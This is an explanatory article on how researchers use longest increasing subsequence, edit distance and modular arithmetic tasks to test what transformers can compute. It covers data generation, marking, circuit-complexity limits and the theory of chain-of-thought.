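# Algorithmic tasks as tests of transformer reasoning: longest increasing subsequence, edit distance and arithmetic

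## Why researchers test transformers on small algorithmic problems

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. To find out what transformers can compute and where they fail, researchers give them small, exactly defined problems, such as finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list of numbers, the edit distance between two strings, or the value of an arithmetic expression. The *problem size*, n, is the number of integers, letters or operators in the input. Researchers choose n, generate examples, and record how accuracy changes as n grows.

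Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, define an algorithmic task as a family of problems, one for each n, that share a single finite description. Parity is about the simplest example. The input is a string of bits, and the answer is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise, so 1011 has parity 1. The same definition applies whether the string has four bits or four million.

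Small algorithmic problems appeal to researchers largely for practical reasons. A short program can generate unlimited examples and grade the answers without a human judge, because each example has exactly one right answer. Computer scientists also know procedures that solve these problems, and often know roughly how much computation any procedure must use. Davidovich and Ringel (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers* that if a task needs more computation than a network performs, the network cannot have learned a general procedure for it. Researchers can conclude this without inspecting the network's inner workings.

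Researchers can also adjust the difficulty of an algorithmic problem through its input length, n. They can double n without changing the rules, the vocabulary or the wording of the question. A longer input usually requires a longer written solution too, and sometimes larger numbers, but researchers can quantify these side effects, which they can't do for the difficulty of a word problem.

### What a word-problem score mixes together

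The usual alternative to algorithmic problems is a fixed benchmark such as GSM8K, which contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems, but public benchmarks leak into training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, another popular benchmark. The model reproduced the missing 40% word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly. For Llama3.1-8B, a comparable model from another developer, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newly released benchmark, Qwen's completion rate fell to zero.

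That leak had already misled people. Reinforcement learning with random rewards had raised Qwen's MATH-500 score in other researchers' experiments, which appeared to show something surprising about learning. Wu and colleagues repeated the training on randomly generated arithmetic expressions, which could be of any length, and only correct rewards gave steady gains. Before this training, Qwen2.5's accuracy on the new expressions fell steadily as the number of calculation steps rose, as expected of a model that has to calculate. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports traces of GSM8K in the training data of four other small models. The traces vanished on a version of the benchmark that redefines the arithmetic operators and keeps everything else the same.

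Rewriting the problems does not fully fix a benchmark. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and varied the names and numbers to produce 50 versions of each. Accuracy dropped across the models they tried, which they took as a sign of weak logical reasoning, with leaked test items as one possible explanation. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez reran 20 of the 25 models, using a statistical model that accounts for differences in question difficulty, and found a significant change in only 8. The new versions also contained systematically larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for half of the cases that remained significant. A drop in score could thus come from models no longer being able to rely on memorized text, from harder arithmetic or from chance, and the original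 design could not separate these causes.

Fresh examples do not remove every kind of contamination either. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes leaked test items from extensive practice: a model trained on 10,000 problems of one type may solve the next by completing a familiar pattern, while a model that has seen only three would have to work out the answer. This objection applies strongly to synthetic tasks, because experimenters routinely train models on tens of thousands of examples of a single task. The best reply is to test on problem sizes outside the training range, where interpolating between familiar examples helps much less.

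### How a transformer computes

The input is a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words in ordinary text and mostly single numbers, letters and operators in these tasks. The model turns each token into a vector of D numbers, where D is the *embedding dimension*, and adds a code for the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and the number of layers is the *depth*. Each layer first applies *attention*, which compares the vector at each position with those at earlier positions, converts the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted average of the other positions' content. A small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. The model predicts the next token from the last vector in the top layer, appends that token to the input, and runs the whole stack again. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*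 (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses this design. Its experiments made longest increasing subsequence, edit distance and arithmetic a standard set of tasks.

In a single forward pass, each layer processes all positions at once but depends on the output of the layer below. The number of layers therefore limits how many operations the model can perform in sequence, however long the input is. This limit matters for *direct prediction*, where the model must give its answer immediately after the input.

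A *chain of thought*, meaning intermediate steps that the model writes before its answer, raises the limit on serial computation. Each written token is fed back in as input, so the next run can build on a result that has already passed through every layer. Feng and colleagues describe this as an increase in effective depth, in proportion to the number of steps. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) state that depth bounds the number of serial computations when there are no written steps, and that with T written steps the number can rise to T. A five-layer model that writes a few hundred tokens can carry out a few hundred dependent operations.

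### Three questions about one bit string

When a transformer gets parity wrong, the failure could have at least three causes. Experiments on harder tasks often give conflicting results because they test different causes.

*Expressivity* concerns whether any setting of the model's weights solves the task. For parity, this depends on the number of layers. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, proved that no one-layer transformer computes parity at all lengths. Their argument uses *average sensitivity*, the number of bits whose flipping would change the answer, averaged over all inputs. Every flip changes the parity, so its average sensitivity is n, the number of input bits. In a one-layer transformer, the final position receives only a fixed number of weighted averages over the bits, and a fixed rule turns these into an answer. Any function of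 that form has average sensitivity of at most about √n, up to logarithmic factors, which is less than n for long enough inputs. Two layers are enough, but the known two-layer constructions rely on ingredients that practical models lack, such as position codes that depend on the total input length. Kozachinskiy and colleagues gave a four-layer construction without those ingredients.

Weights that compute parity exist, but the task is *learnable* only if training finds them. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that reduces error, and for parity that direction is very hard to detect. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) analyses a version in which the answer is the parity of an unknown subset of the bits. A guess that is wrong about even one member of the subset agrees with the truth exactly half the time,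 so the error hardly changes as the guess gets closer. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, add a geometric reason. They proved that weights which compute a highly sensitive function sit at isolated points, so when inputs are long, a tiny random change to the weights produces a very different function. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) shows that the random weights training starts from almost surely fail parity once inputs are long enough. In practice, the small transformers that Altabaa and colleagues trained could not fit even their own training examples.

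*Length generalization* means giving correct answers on inputs longer than any in training. A model can fail at this even if it does well at the lengths it was trained on. Hahn and Rofin's result implies that a parity solution that is even slightly off will fail on sufficiently long strings, even if the exact solution would work at every length. By contrast, transformers learn majority (whether more than half of the bits are ones) and extend it to longer inputs. Its average sensitivity grows only like √n, and one layer can express it by averaging. *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) tries to measure such differences. For four tasks on bit strings, it estimates the share of all weight settings of a single-layer model that solve each task at length n. Where that share shrank faster as n grew, trained models did worse at ten times their maximum training length.

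Davidovich and Ringel think that a test of length generalization is too strict if it demands perfect transfer with no new examples, since attention spreads thinner over longer inputs and even a sound procedure may need recalibrating. They allow a model some further training on larger sizes and still count the task as captured, provided the number of extra examples grows only with the logarithm of the size increase. By that standard, their transformers captured sorting but not shortest paths in a graph.

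Written steps help with parity in a way that the depth argument alone does not explain. The model can write the running parity after each bit, so each new entry depends only on the previous entry and the next bit. Hahn and Rofin showed that the sensitivity of every step stays bounded, and in their experiment the solution stayed stable even at lengths around 300. Since a transformer can already express parity without written steps, the benefit is that the steps make parity easier to learn. A chain of thought can therefore raise accuracy either by adding depth or by making a task easier to learn, and an experiment that only compares accuracy with and without it will not show which.

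### Circuit classes and number precision

Most proofs about expressivity compare transformers with Boolean circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates (AND, OR, NOT) with no loops, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit accepts only one input length, so theorists speak of a *family*, with one circuit for every n. The comparison is a natural one, because a circuit of fixed depth and a transformer of fixed depth both do a great deal in parallel and little in sequence. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023), in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, survey the results, which mostly involve three classes of problems:

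- **AC0** contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, if each gate may take any number of inputs and the number of gates grows no faster than some power of n. Parity and majority both lie outside it.
- **TC0** also allows majority gates, which output 1 when at least half of their inputs are 1. That is enough for counting, and so for parity, sorting, multiplication and division.
- **NC1** limits AND and OR gates to two inputs but lets the depth grow with the logarithm of n. The growth in depth is slow: as in a knockout tournament, where ten rounds settle 1,024 entrants, ten layers of two-input gates can combine 1,024 inputs into one output, and each further layer doubles that number.

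Each class contains the one before. Researchers widely believe that TC0 is smaller than NC1, and many theorems about transformers depend on that conjecture. Composing a long list of rearrangements of five objects is a standard example of a problem that is in NC1 but probably not in TC0.

The complexity class that bounds a transformer depends on how many bits it uses for each internal number. Under *logarithmic precision*, the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length, and a transformer of fixed depth that answers directly can solve only problems in TC0. Li and colleagues proved that this limit drops to AC0 under *constant precision*, where the number of bits stays the same at every length. One reason for the gap is that small attention weights get rounded to zero. A transformer can count the ones in a string of length n by giving each position a weight of 1/n, but with a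 fixed number of bits, this method fails once n is large enough for 1/n to round to zero.

Real hardware has constant precision, storing numbers in 16 or 32 bits. Feng and colleagues still defend logarithmic precision as realistic because 16 or 32 is tiny next to an input of 2,048 tokens. At current input lengths, the two assumptions are hard to tell apart, since numbering the positions in a 128,000-token input takes 17 bits. The choice matters when the input length n grows without limit. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) shows that the TC0 limit holds even at levels of precision far beyond anything practical.

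Transformers can exceed this limit by writing out intermediate steps. Li and colleagues proved that with T steps, constant precision and an embedding dimension logarithmic in the input length n, a fixed-depth transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve. But if the number of steps grows only logarithmically with n, the transformer can still solve only problems in AC0.

### From growing n to one fixed n

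Feng and colleagues proved, assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ, that direct prediction fails on arithmetic expressions. More precisely, for any fixed depth, and an embedding dimension that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size n, there is some n at which no such transformer solves the task. The theorem does not specify that n, which might be 20 or 20 billion. Solving the task here means answering every input correctly, so a model that errs on one input in a million fails, even though it would score 100% on most test sets.

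A task also has finitely many inputs at any single n. Parity on ten bits has 1,024, so a large enough model could store all the answers in a table. Strobl and colleagues say this is why theorists insist on unbounded length, since the distinctions between classes collapse once there is a maximum length. A table for 300 bits would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe, but a model might still use another shortcut that works only up to 300 bits.

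In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculated how long an input a fixed-depth transformer can handle when recognizing regular languages, the patterns that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognize by reading a string once. For some of these languages, no fixed-depth transformer can handle inputs of every length, again assuming the usual conjecture. Yet their construction recognizes them up to length 107 with 32 layers and up to about 440,000 with 80 layers, depths that ordinary language models already have. The impossibility result may therefore never matter for inputs of practical length.

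Parity shows the same gap between theorem and experiment. One layer provably cannot compute it for all n, but Li and colleagues found one layer sufficient at the lengths they trained on. Conversely, four layers can express parity at every length, but four-layer models still fail to learn it. A theorem about growing n gives a reason to expect accuracy to fall at some point as n increases, but researchers have to train models at a range of sizes and measure their accuracy to find out where.

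## How the three tasks are defined, generated and marked

Many of these measurements use three tasks that Feng and colleagues specified in detail: longest increasing subsequence (LIS), edit distance (ED) and arithmetic expressions. LIS and ED are standard examples of *dynamic programming*, which solves a problem by filling in a table of subproblems, each computed from earlier entries. Arithmetic needs no table, but it is also solved in steps that build on earlier ones. A short program can therefore write out the intermediate steps for any input in all three tasks.

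### Longest increasing subsequence

A subsequence keeps some of the numbers in a list, in their original order, and drops the rest. The task is to find the length of the longest subsequence in which every number is strictly larger than the one before. In the list 3 1 4 1 5 2 6, one of the longest such subsequences is 3 4 5 6, so the answer is 4.

Checking every subsequence is hopeless for long lists, because their number doubles with each extra element. The standard method needs only one table entry per position. Write s(i) for the i-th number and T(i) for the length of the longest rising subsequence that ends at position i. Then

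T(i) = 1 + the largest T(j) among earlier positions j with s(j) < s(i),

or simply 1 if no earlier number is smaller.

| List | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The 5, for example, can extend any subsequence that ends in one of the four numbers before it. The longest of these ends in 4 and has length 2, so the entry for 5 is 3. The answer is the largest entry in the table, which may not be the last.

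### Edit distance

Edit distance is the lowest total cost of turning one string into another by inserting, deleting and replacing letters. In the usual version, which *Loop invariants* (2012) sets out, every operation costs 1. Feng and colleagues assign a cost of 2 to an insertion or a deletion and 3 to a replacement, so a replacement costs more than either of the other operations but less than a deletion plus an insertion.

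Let T(j, k) be the lowest cost of turning the first j letters of the first string into the first k letters of the second. Building k letters from nothing takes k insertions, so T(0, k) = 2k, and in the same way T(j, 0) = 2j. Every other entry is the smallest of three candidates:

- T(j, k−1) + 2, for inserting the k-th letter of the second string
- T(j−1, k) + 2, for deleting the j-th letter of the first string
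- T(j−1, k−1) + 3, for replacing one letter with the other, or just T(j−1, k−1) if the two letters are already the same

For "abc" and "bcd", the full table is:

| | nothing | b | bc | bcd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **nothing** | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| **a** | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| **ab** | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| **abc** | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The last entry compares c with d. Its candidates are 2 + 2 from the left, 6 + 2 from above and 4 + 3 from the diagonal, so the answer is the smallest, 4. This total comes from deleting the a and adding a d at the end. Replacing all three letters would total 9.

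### Arithmetic modulo 11

In the arithmetic task, the input is an expression made of numbers, the four basic operations and brackets, and the answer is its value. Feng and colleagues calculate modulo 11, keeping only the remainder after division by 11. So 5×10 = 50 becomes 6, and 1−2 = −1 becomes 10. Division also gives whole numbers. For example, 3÷4 is 9, because 4×9 = 36 leaves a remainder of 3. Every value is therefore a whole number from 0 to 10, which fits in one token.

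The recurrence here is the ordinary rule for compound expressions: find the values of the left and right parts, then combine them with the operator between them. A written solution carries out one operation at a time and copies the rest:

1+5×(1−2) = 1+5×10 = 1+6 = 7

### How the generators work

Feng and colleagues generated a million training examples and 100,000 test examples for each task and size. The arithmetic expressions had 4, 5 or 6 operators, the lists for longest increasing subsequence had 50, 80 or 100 numbers, and the strings for edit distance averaged 12, 16 or 20 letters. Yuntian Gu, a co-author, has published the code.

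The arithmetic generator works backwards from the answer. It starts with a number from 0 to 10, say 7. It then randomly picks a number in the expression and one of the four operators, and replaces the number with two numbers that give the same value modulo 11 under that operator. The 7 might become 1+6, the 6 might become 5×10, and the 10 might become (1−2), in brackets because it follows a multiplication sign. After n rounds the expression has n operators. The worked solution is the same sequence of steps in reverse.

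For LIS, the generator plants rising runs in the list:

1. Draw a number l between 3 and n, which sets how much of the list will be in runs.
2. Choose one, two or three runs at random, and choose where to cut the l numbers into runs.
3. Draw l numbers between 101 and 250, and sort each run into rising order.
4. Draw the remaining n − l numbers from the same range and insert them at random places.

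If the planted numbers are all different, the longest of the t runs contains at least l/t of them, so the answer is at least l/t. It can be larger, because a subsequence may include inserted numbers or continue from one run into the next. In the sample 103 107 109 112 101 103 105 107 115 109 111 113 102, the answer is 7. The longest increasing subsequence starts at 101, skips 115 and ends at 113.

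For edit distance, the generator picks between three and ten letters of the alphabet and builds a random first string of n letters from them. In 40% of cases, the second string is also a random string of these letters, with a length between n−3 and n+2. In the other 60%, the generator copies the first string and makes n random edits to the copy, starting again if the resulting length is outside the same range. That is a lot of edits for a string of n letters, although Feng and colleagues describe these pairs as having a small edit distance. If deletions, replacements and insertions are equally likely, only about half of the original letters remain. *On Expressive Power of Looped Transformers* (2024) uses the same procedure and edit costs for longer strings.

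### Why uniformly random inputs would make weaker tests

Feng and colleagues say only that they planted runs, rather than drawing every number at random, to make LIS "challenging enough". A classical result in probability suggests a more specific reason. In a random ordering of n different numbers, the longest rising subsequence has a length close to 2√n when n is large, and the typical spread around that value grows only about as fast as the sixth root of n. At n = 100, nearly all answers would lie between about 12 and 21, and a model that ignored the list and always gave the most common length would be right roughly one time in five. Planted runs spread the answers over a much wider range.

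Random pairs of strings have a similar weakness, because the edit distance between them is nearly proportional to their length. Mixing random pairs with corrupted copies or changing the size of the alphabet varies the distance at a given length. Random arithmetic expressions produce too many zeros. The product of two random numbers modulo 11 is zero 17% of the time, compared with 9% if all eleven values were equally likely. Random expressions also sometimes divide by zero. Drawing the answer uniformly and then building an expression that equals it avoids both problems.

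The effect can be extreme in tasks with a yes-or-no answer. Altabaa and colleagues include a task that asks whether every bit in a string is 1. If the string were 8 fair random bits, a model that always answered no would score 99.6%. They therefore make each bit a 1 with probability 2^(−1/n), where n is the string's length, so that both answers are equally common at every length. For n = 8, this probability is about 92%.

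Even when the answers are balanced, a model can still guess from clues about how the input was generated. About half of the neighbouring pairs in a random list rise, while all of them do inside a planted run. A model can therefore count rising pairs to estimate how much of the list is in runs, and so roughly how large the answer is, without finding any subsequence. In edit distance, a long stretch shared by both strings suggests that one is a corrupted copy of the other and that the edit distance is lower. Modular arithmetic has far fewer such clues, because knowing one term of a sum doesn't help predict the total if the other term is unknown. Multiplication by zero is an exception, since the product is zero whatever the other factors are.

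Altabaa and colleagues ran into this problem with strings of brackets. Testing whether a model can recognise properly nested brackets requires examples of badly nested ones, and they found it difficult to design these without leaving a shortcut, such as unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. So they used only correct strings and asked the model to list the brackets that could legally come next at every position.

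### What the model learns to write

Each example exists in two versions. One contains the input, the steps and the answer. For direct prediction, Feng and colleagues delete the steps and change nothing else. The worked examples from above would look like this, without separators:

| Task | Input | Steps | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIS | 103 101 104 101 105 102 106 | 1 1 2 1 3 2 4 | 4 |
| ED | a b c, b c d | 3 5 7, 2 4 6, 4 2 4 | 4 |
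| Arithmetic | 1+5×(1−2) = | 1+5×10 = 1+6 = | 7 |

The LIS numbers start at 101 so that no input number looks like a table entry. The written ED table leaves out the border row and column, as in the sample for the same task in *Enhancing Auto-regressive Chain-of-Thought through Loop-Aligned Reasoning* (2025).

The two versions differ in the feedback they give during training as well as in the computation they allow. A model that writes steps receives feedback on every token of the steps and the answer, while a direct-prediction model receives it only on the answer. For a list of 100 numbers, that means 101 corrected outputs per example instead of one. A gap in accuracy between the two could therefore come partly from the extra feedback.

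The table in Feng and colleagues' format shows each entry but not the calculation behind it. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) includes that calculation in its steps for another dynamic-programming problem, finding the highest sum of numbers chosen from a list with no two adjacent. For example, one entry is written as max(5, 1 + 2, 0) = 5. In Feng and colleagues' format, the model would write only the final 5 and have to make the comparison internally, in a single pass through its layers.

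The three tasks also require very different numbers of tokens for the same problem size. Yang, Ackermann and colleagues (2024), in *Do Efficient Transformers Really Save Computation?*, reuse the tasks and report the output length L, which counts all tokens in the sequence, including the input. For edit distance and arithmetic, L is the maximum length.

| Task | Problem size n | Output length L |
|---|---|---|
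| LIS | 40, 110, 175, 250 numbers | 83, 223, 353, 503 |
| ED | 6, 12, 16, 20 letters on average | 72, 210, 342, 506 |
| Arithmetic | 6, 10, 13, 16 operators | 87, 221, 355, 505 |

The LIS lengths equal 2n + 3, enough for the list, a table of the same length and three more tokens. The ED lengths equal (n + 2)(n + 3), because the table has a row for each letter of one string and a column for each letter of the other. ED on 20-letter strings therefore takes about as many tokens as LIS on a list of 250 numbers. Arithmetic solutions also grow faster than n, because each step copies what remains of the expression.

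In all three tasks, every number is a single token. This avoids the problem of handling digits, which a later section covers, but the model has to learn the order of all 150 input numbers from examples, because nothing in the token for 103 shows that it is smaller than 107. Single tokens also cause trouble when researchers test on longer inputs than they trained on. A model trained on lists of up to 50 numbers never sees 51 as a table entry, and it may fail on a longer list only because that token is unfamiliar. Altabaa and colleagues guard against this in a task where the model must look up the bit at a given position. Each position has its own token, so when they test on longer inputs, they ask only about the first 20 positions, all of which occur in training.

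### A shorter LIS table than the theory assumes

Feng and colleagues proved that a transformer of constant size can solve a broad class of dynamic-programming problems if it writes out the table. They assume that each entry depends on fixed numbers of input tokens and earlier entries. Edit distance meets this condition, since each entry depends on only two letters and three neighbouring entries. The LIS recurrence above does not, because the hundredth entry may depend on all 99 before it.

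To bring LIS within the theorem, they use a table with two indices. T(j, k) is now the length of the longest rising subsequence that ends at position j and whose second-last number stands at position k or earlier. The first entry for each position is T(j, 0) = 1. After that,

T(j, k) = the larger of T(j, k−1) and T(k, k−1) + 1, if s(k) < s(j),

and otherwise T(j, k) = T(j, k−1). Each entry now needs at most two earlier entries and two numbers from the list. For the list 3 1 4, the entries are 1 for the first number, 1 1 for the second and 1 2 2 for the third. A list of n numbers needs n(n + 1)/2 entries, which comes to 5,050 at n = 100, compared with 100 in the simple table.

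For the training data they chose the simple table, because its much shorter output let them use longer lists. They acknowledge that it does not strictly satisfy their assumptions, but report that the transformer learned it easily. Success on the LIS data therefore does not directly test the theorem. It does not contradict the theorem either, because an attention layer can pick out the largest value among many positions at once. The proof itself uses attention this way to find the final maximum.

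For both LIS and ED, the theorem and the training data also differ in what each step contains. In the theorem, each written step is a vector that contains both the index of a subproblem and its answer. The training text contains only the answers, as ordinary tokens, so the model has to keep track of its place in the table.

### Test sets, marking and chance

Feng and colleagues removed duplicates between the training and test sets so that a model could not score by recalling an example it had seen. This hardly matters for LIS, because there are more than 10^108 possible lists of 50 numbers, and a million training examples will almost never contain one from the test set. Duplicates are more of a concern for arithmetic, since fewer than 600 million expressions have four operators. Overlap becomes unavoidable on very short inputs. Altabaa and colleagues point out that there are only 256 distinct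 bit strings of length 8, so the same string can appear in both their training and test sets.

Feng and colleagues mark an example by letting the model write until it produces an end marker, then comparing the last value with the correct answer. They do not mark the steps. Yang and colleagues mark examples the same way.

The resulting accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how often a guess would succeed, and that can change with n. Altabaa and colleagues therefore report a normalized accuracy,

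(a − b) / (1 − b),

where a is the measured accuracy and b is the accuracy of the best constant answer at that input size. Pure guessing scores 0 and perfect performance scores 1. In their majority task, a tie between zeros and ones counts as 1. Ties are common in short strings, so always answering 1 is right 64% of the time at n = 8 but only 52% at n = 256. A raw accuracy of 70% thus corresponds to about 17% at the shorter length and 37% at the longer one. The baseline shifts even more in a task that requires three successive look-ups in a string. Short strings often lack the symbol that a look-up needs, so the answer "none" is right 68% of the time at n = 8, while from n = 32 onwards the best constant answer is right only about a quarter of the time.

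Feng and colleagues report raw accuracy. This matters little for arithmetic, where a constant guess is right about one time in eleven at every n. For LIS and ED, the range of possible answers widens as inputs get longer, so a guess should succeed less often, and this could explain part of a fall in a direct-prediction model's accuracy. Normalization would correct for constant guesses, but not for a model that estimates the answer from summary statistics such as the number of rising pairs in a list. A stricter baseline would be the accuracy of the best predictor that sees only such statistics.

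### Correct answers from wrong steps

Marking only the final answer can also give credit for a faulty solution. In the LIS example, a model that wrote 1 instead of 2 for the sixth entry would still find a maximum of 4. In edit distance, a wrong entry does not affect the answer if the optimal path does not pass through it. In the sample table in *Enhancing Auto-regressive Chain-of-Thought*, the first row ends in 7 where the recurrence gives 8, but the final answer of 2 is still correct. In arithmetic modulo 11, a faulty solution that ends on an effectively random value will still be right one time in eleven.

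*Enhancing Auto-regressive Chain-of-Thought through Loop-Aligned Reasoning* also gives evidence that this happens in practice. The researchers first tested a transformer that had learned to write steps for lists of up to 100 numbers on slightly longer lists. At 105 numbers, the model still placed its separators correctly and got most of the early table entries right, but the later entries were increasingly wrong. The researchers then retrained the model on its own solutions to longer problems in all three tasks, keeping only those with a correct final answer. Accuracy rose only slightly, which they attribute to wrong steps in the solutions that had passed the check.

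Retraining on solutions from a second model, whose steps were more than 90% correct token by token, helped much more. Some of the benefit may have come from practice on longer problems rather than from better steps, because the second model's solutions covered lists of up to 120 numbers, compared with 105 for the first model's own solutions.

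## Answering at once compared with writing out the steps

Feng and colleagues wanted to know why language models do so much better at mathematics when they write out their working. They proved what a transformer can express when it answers directly and when it uses a chain of thought, and then trained small models both ways. The tasks were arithmetic, LIS, edit distance and solving systems of m linear equations in m unknowns. In the arithmetic and equation tasks, all numbers are remainders modulo a prime p, which was 11 in the experiments.

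### Why direct prediction fails on long expressions

The impossibility theorem for arithmetic assumes logarithmic precision and that TC0 and NC1 differ, and it also has a version for linear equations. A wide enough transformer can solve problems of any single size, but both theorems show that, at fixed depth, the embedding dimension would have to outgrow every power of the problem size to handle all sizes.

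The proof for arithmetic builds on the TC0 limit for fixed-depth transformers, which Merrill and Sabharwal had already proved. Feng and colleagues added that arithmetic is *NC1-hard*, meaning that anyone who could evaluate arithmetic expressions cheaply could also solve every problem in NC1 cheaply. They showed this by translating a problem that is already known to be NC1-hard, working out whether a logical formula is true, into arithmetic:

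| Logic | Arithmetic |
|---|---|
| NOT a | 1 − a |
| a AND b | a × b |
| a OR b | 1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b) |

With 1 for true and 0 for false, the formula (1 AND 0) OR (NOT 0) becomes 1 − (1 − 1×0) × (1 − (1 − 0)), which equals 1, so the formula is true. Every intermediate value is 0 or 1, so the translation works for any p. The translation only requires matching brackets, which TC0 circuits can do by counting. Therefore, if a fixed-depth transformer could evaluate every arithmetic expression directly, a TC0 circuit could translate and evaluate any logical formula, and TC0 would equal NC1.

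For linear equations, Feng and colleagues start with a machine that has a fixed set of states and reads a string one symbol at a time. For some such machines, deciding whether they accept a string is NC1-hard. The equations have one unknown for each state at each point in the string, which equals 1 if the machine is in that state at that point and 0 otherwise. Each equation links a state to the states that lead to it, and one further unknown equals 1 exactly when the machine accepts. They put that unknown first in the answer, so if a transformer solved the equations directly, its first token would have to show whether the machine accepts the string.

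Arithmetic becomes hard when expressions are nested, because the value of an outer bracket depends on the values inside it. The difficulty of these problems doesn't come from the number of operations. Adding n numbers takes n − 1 operations, but a TC0 circuit can add them all in parallel. A test set of flat sums would therefore not test the theorem, however long the sums were.

### How a small transformer can write out the solution

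A transformer that writes out the steps can solve arithmetic expressions up to any chosen length with five layers and five attention heads per layer. (Heads are attention operations that run in parallel within a layer.) For linear equations, four layers with five heads each are enough. In both cases the embedding dimension does not depend on the problem size.

Feng and colleagues prove this by specifying the weights. Take the worked solution from earlier:

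1+5×(1−2) = 1+5×10 = 1+6 = 7

Each stage copies the previous one and changes a single place. At each token, the transformer therefore only has to choose between copying and calculating, and the choice depends on just a few neighbouring tokens. It can combine two numbers joined by × or ÷ unless another × or ÷ comes just before them. It can combine two numbers joined by + or − if they are at the start of the expression or of a bracket and no × or ÷ follows. If several pairs qualify, it takes the leftmost.

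Attention does the copying. Suppose that position i needs the content of position i − 1. Attention scores each earlier position j by multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. Let position i supply the list ((i−1)², i−1, 1) and position j the list (−1, 2j, −j²). The score is then

−(i−1)² + 2j(i−1) − j² = −(i − 1 − j)²,

which is 0 for j = i − 1 and at most −1 for every other position. The layer scales up the scores and turns them into weights by exponentiating them. With a scale factor of 12, each of the other positions gets at most e^−12, or about six millionths, of the weight of the right one, so the weighted average is almost exactly a copy. Attention can also count. A head that averages over all earlier positions finds the fraction of tokens that are equals signs, and multiplying that fraction by i gives their number.

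The feed-forward network does the calculating, mainly by storing a look-up table. Suppose the transformer has just written "1+5×" after the first equals sign. It produces the next token, 10, as follows:

1. The first two layers count the equals signs and measure the distance back to the last one. This tells the transformer which stage it is writing and how far along it is.
2. In the third layer, five heads fetch the next five tokens from the corresponding place in the previous stage: ( 1 − 2 ). The look-up table gives the result, 10, and records that the expression has become four tokens shorter.
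3. The fourth layer checks that no calculation has already taken place in this stage.
4. The fifth layer handles the tokens after the calculation. It copies them from four places further along, to allow for the shorter expression.

The transformer can determine what to calculate from at most six tokens at a time, however long the expression is, so its size need not grow with n.

A network whose size is the same at every n can still be large. The look-up table covers combinations of up to six tokens, and in the proof the feed-forward network's width can grow with the sixth power of p. For p = 11, that is about 1.8 million, compared with 1,024 in the models that Feng and colleagues trained. The theorem also allows different weights for each maximum length, so weights that work up to one length may fail beyond it.

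Linear equations follow the same pattern, with Gaussian elimination as the written procedure. Each stage removes one unknown from all the equations but one. In this sample from the training data, I leave out terms with a zero coefficient:

| Stage | Equation 1 | Equation 2 | Equation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 3x₃ = 8 | x₁ + 7x₂ = 0 | 2x₂ + x₃ = 1 |
| 1 | x₁ + 7x₂ + 7x₃ = 4 | 4x₃ = 7 | 2x₂ + x₃ = 1 |
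| 2 | x₁ + 9x₃ = 6 | x₂ + 6x₃ = 6 | 4x₃ = 7 |
| 3 | x₁ = 4 | x₂ = 1 | x₃ = 10 |

Both constructions require access to any earlier token. A recurrent neural network, an older design, lacks this access because it compresses everything it has read into a state of fixed size. Feng and colleagues proved that its state would have to grow at least as fast as n/log n to write the same arithmetic solutions, because the first step it writes must reproduce nearly the whole expression from memory.

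### The theorem for dynamic programming

The theorem for dynamic programming covers tables in which a rule f computes each entry from a fixed number of input tokens and earlier entries. The rule may also use the entry's index and the input length. The final answer must be the maximum, minimum or sum of some of the entries, possibly followed by one more simple calculation. For every such problem that meets four assumptions, and for every maximum length n, some transformer of constant size writes out the table and answers every input correctly. The assumptions are:

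- The number of entries, and every value in the input, table and answer, grows no faster than some power of n.
- A feed-forward network of constant size can work out which tokens and earlier entries a new entry needs, and can compute f.
- Such a network can also work out which entry comes next.
- Such a network can tell which entries count towards the final answer.

Edit distance meets all of these assumptions. The entry after (j, k) is (j, k+1), or the start of the next row if the row is complete. The transformer computes the next index, uses one head each to fetch the two letters and the three neighbouring entries, and takes the smallest of the three candidates. LIS meets the assumptions only with the longer, two-index table.

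The assumptions, which Feng and colleagues call mild, exclude some standard problems as stated. They require the index alone to determine which earlier entries to consult, but in the problem of packing a knapsack up to a weight limit, the choice of entry depends on the weight of the next item. One more layer should solve this, because the transformer can first fetch the weight and then the entry. Feng and colleagues suggest the same remedy for a similar mismatch in one of their own examples.

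That example also provides the study's only impossibility result for dynamic programming. A *context-free grammar* is a set of rewriting rules, such as those that generate all properly nested strings of brackets, and the task is to decide whether the rules can generate a given string. For some grammars this task is NC1-hard, so direct prediction fails under the same conditions as for arithmetic. The study has no such result for LIS or edit distance, so its theorems would not explain poor direct-prediction performance on either task at any length.

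### What the trained models did

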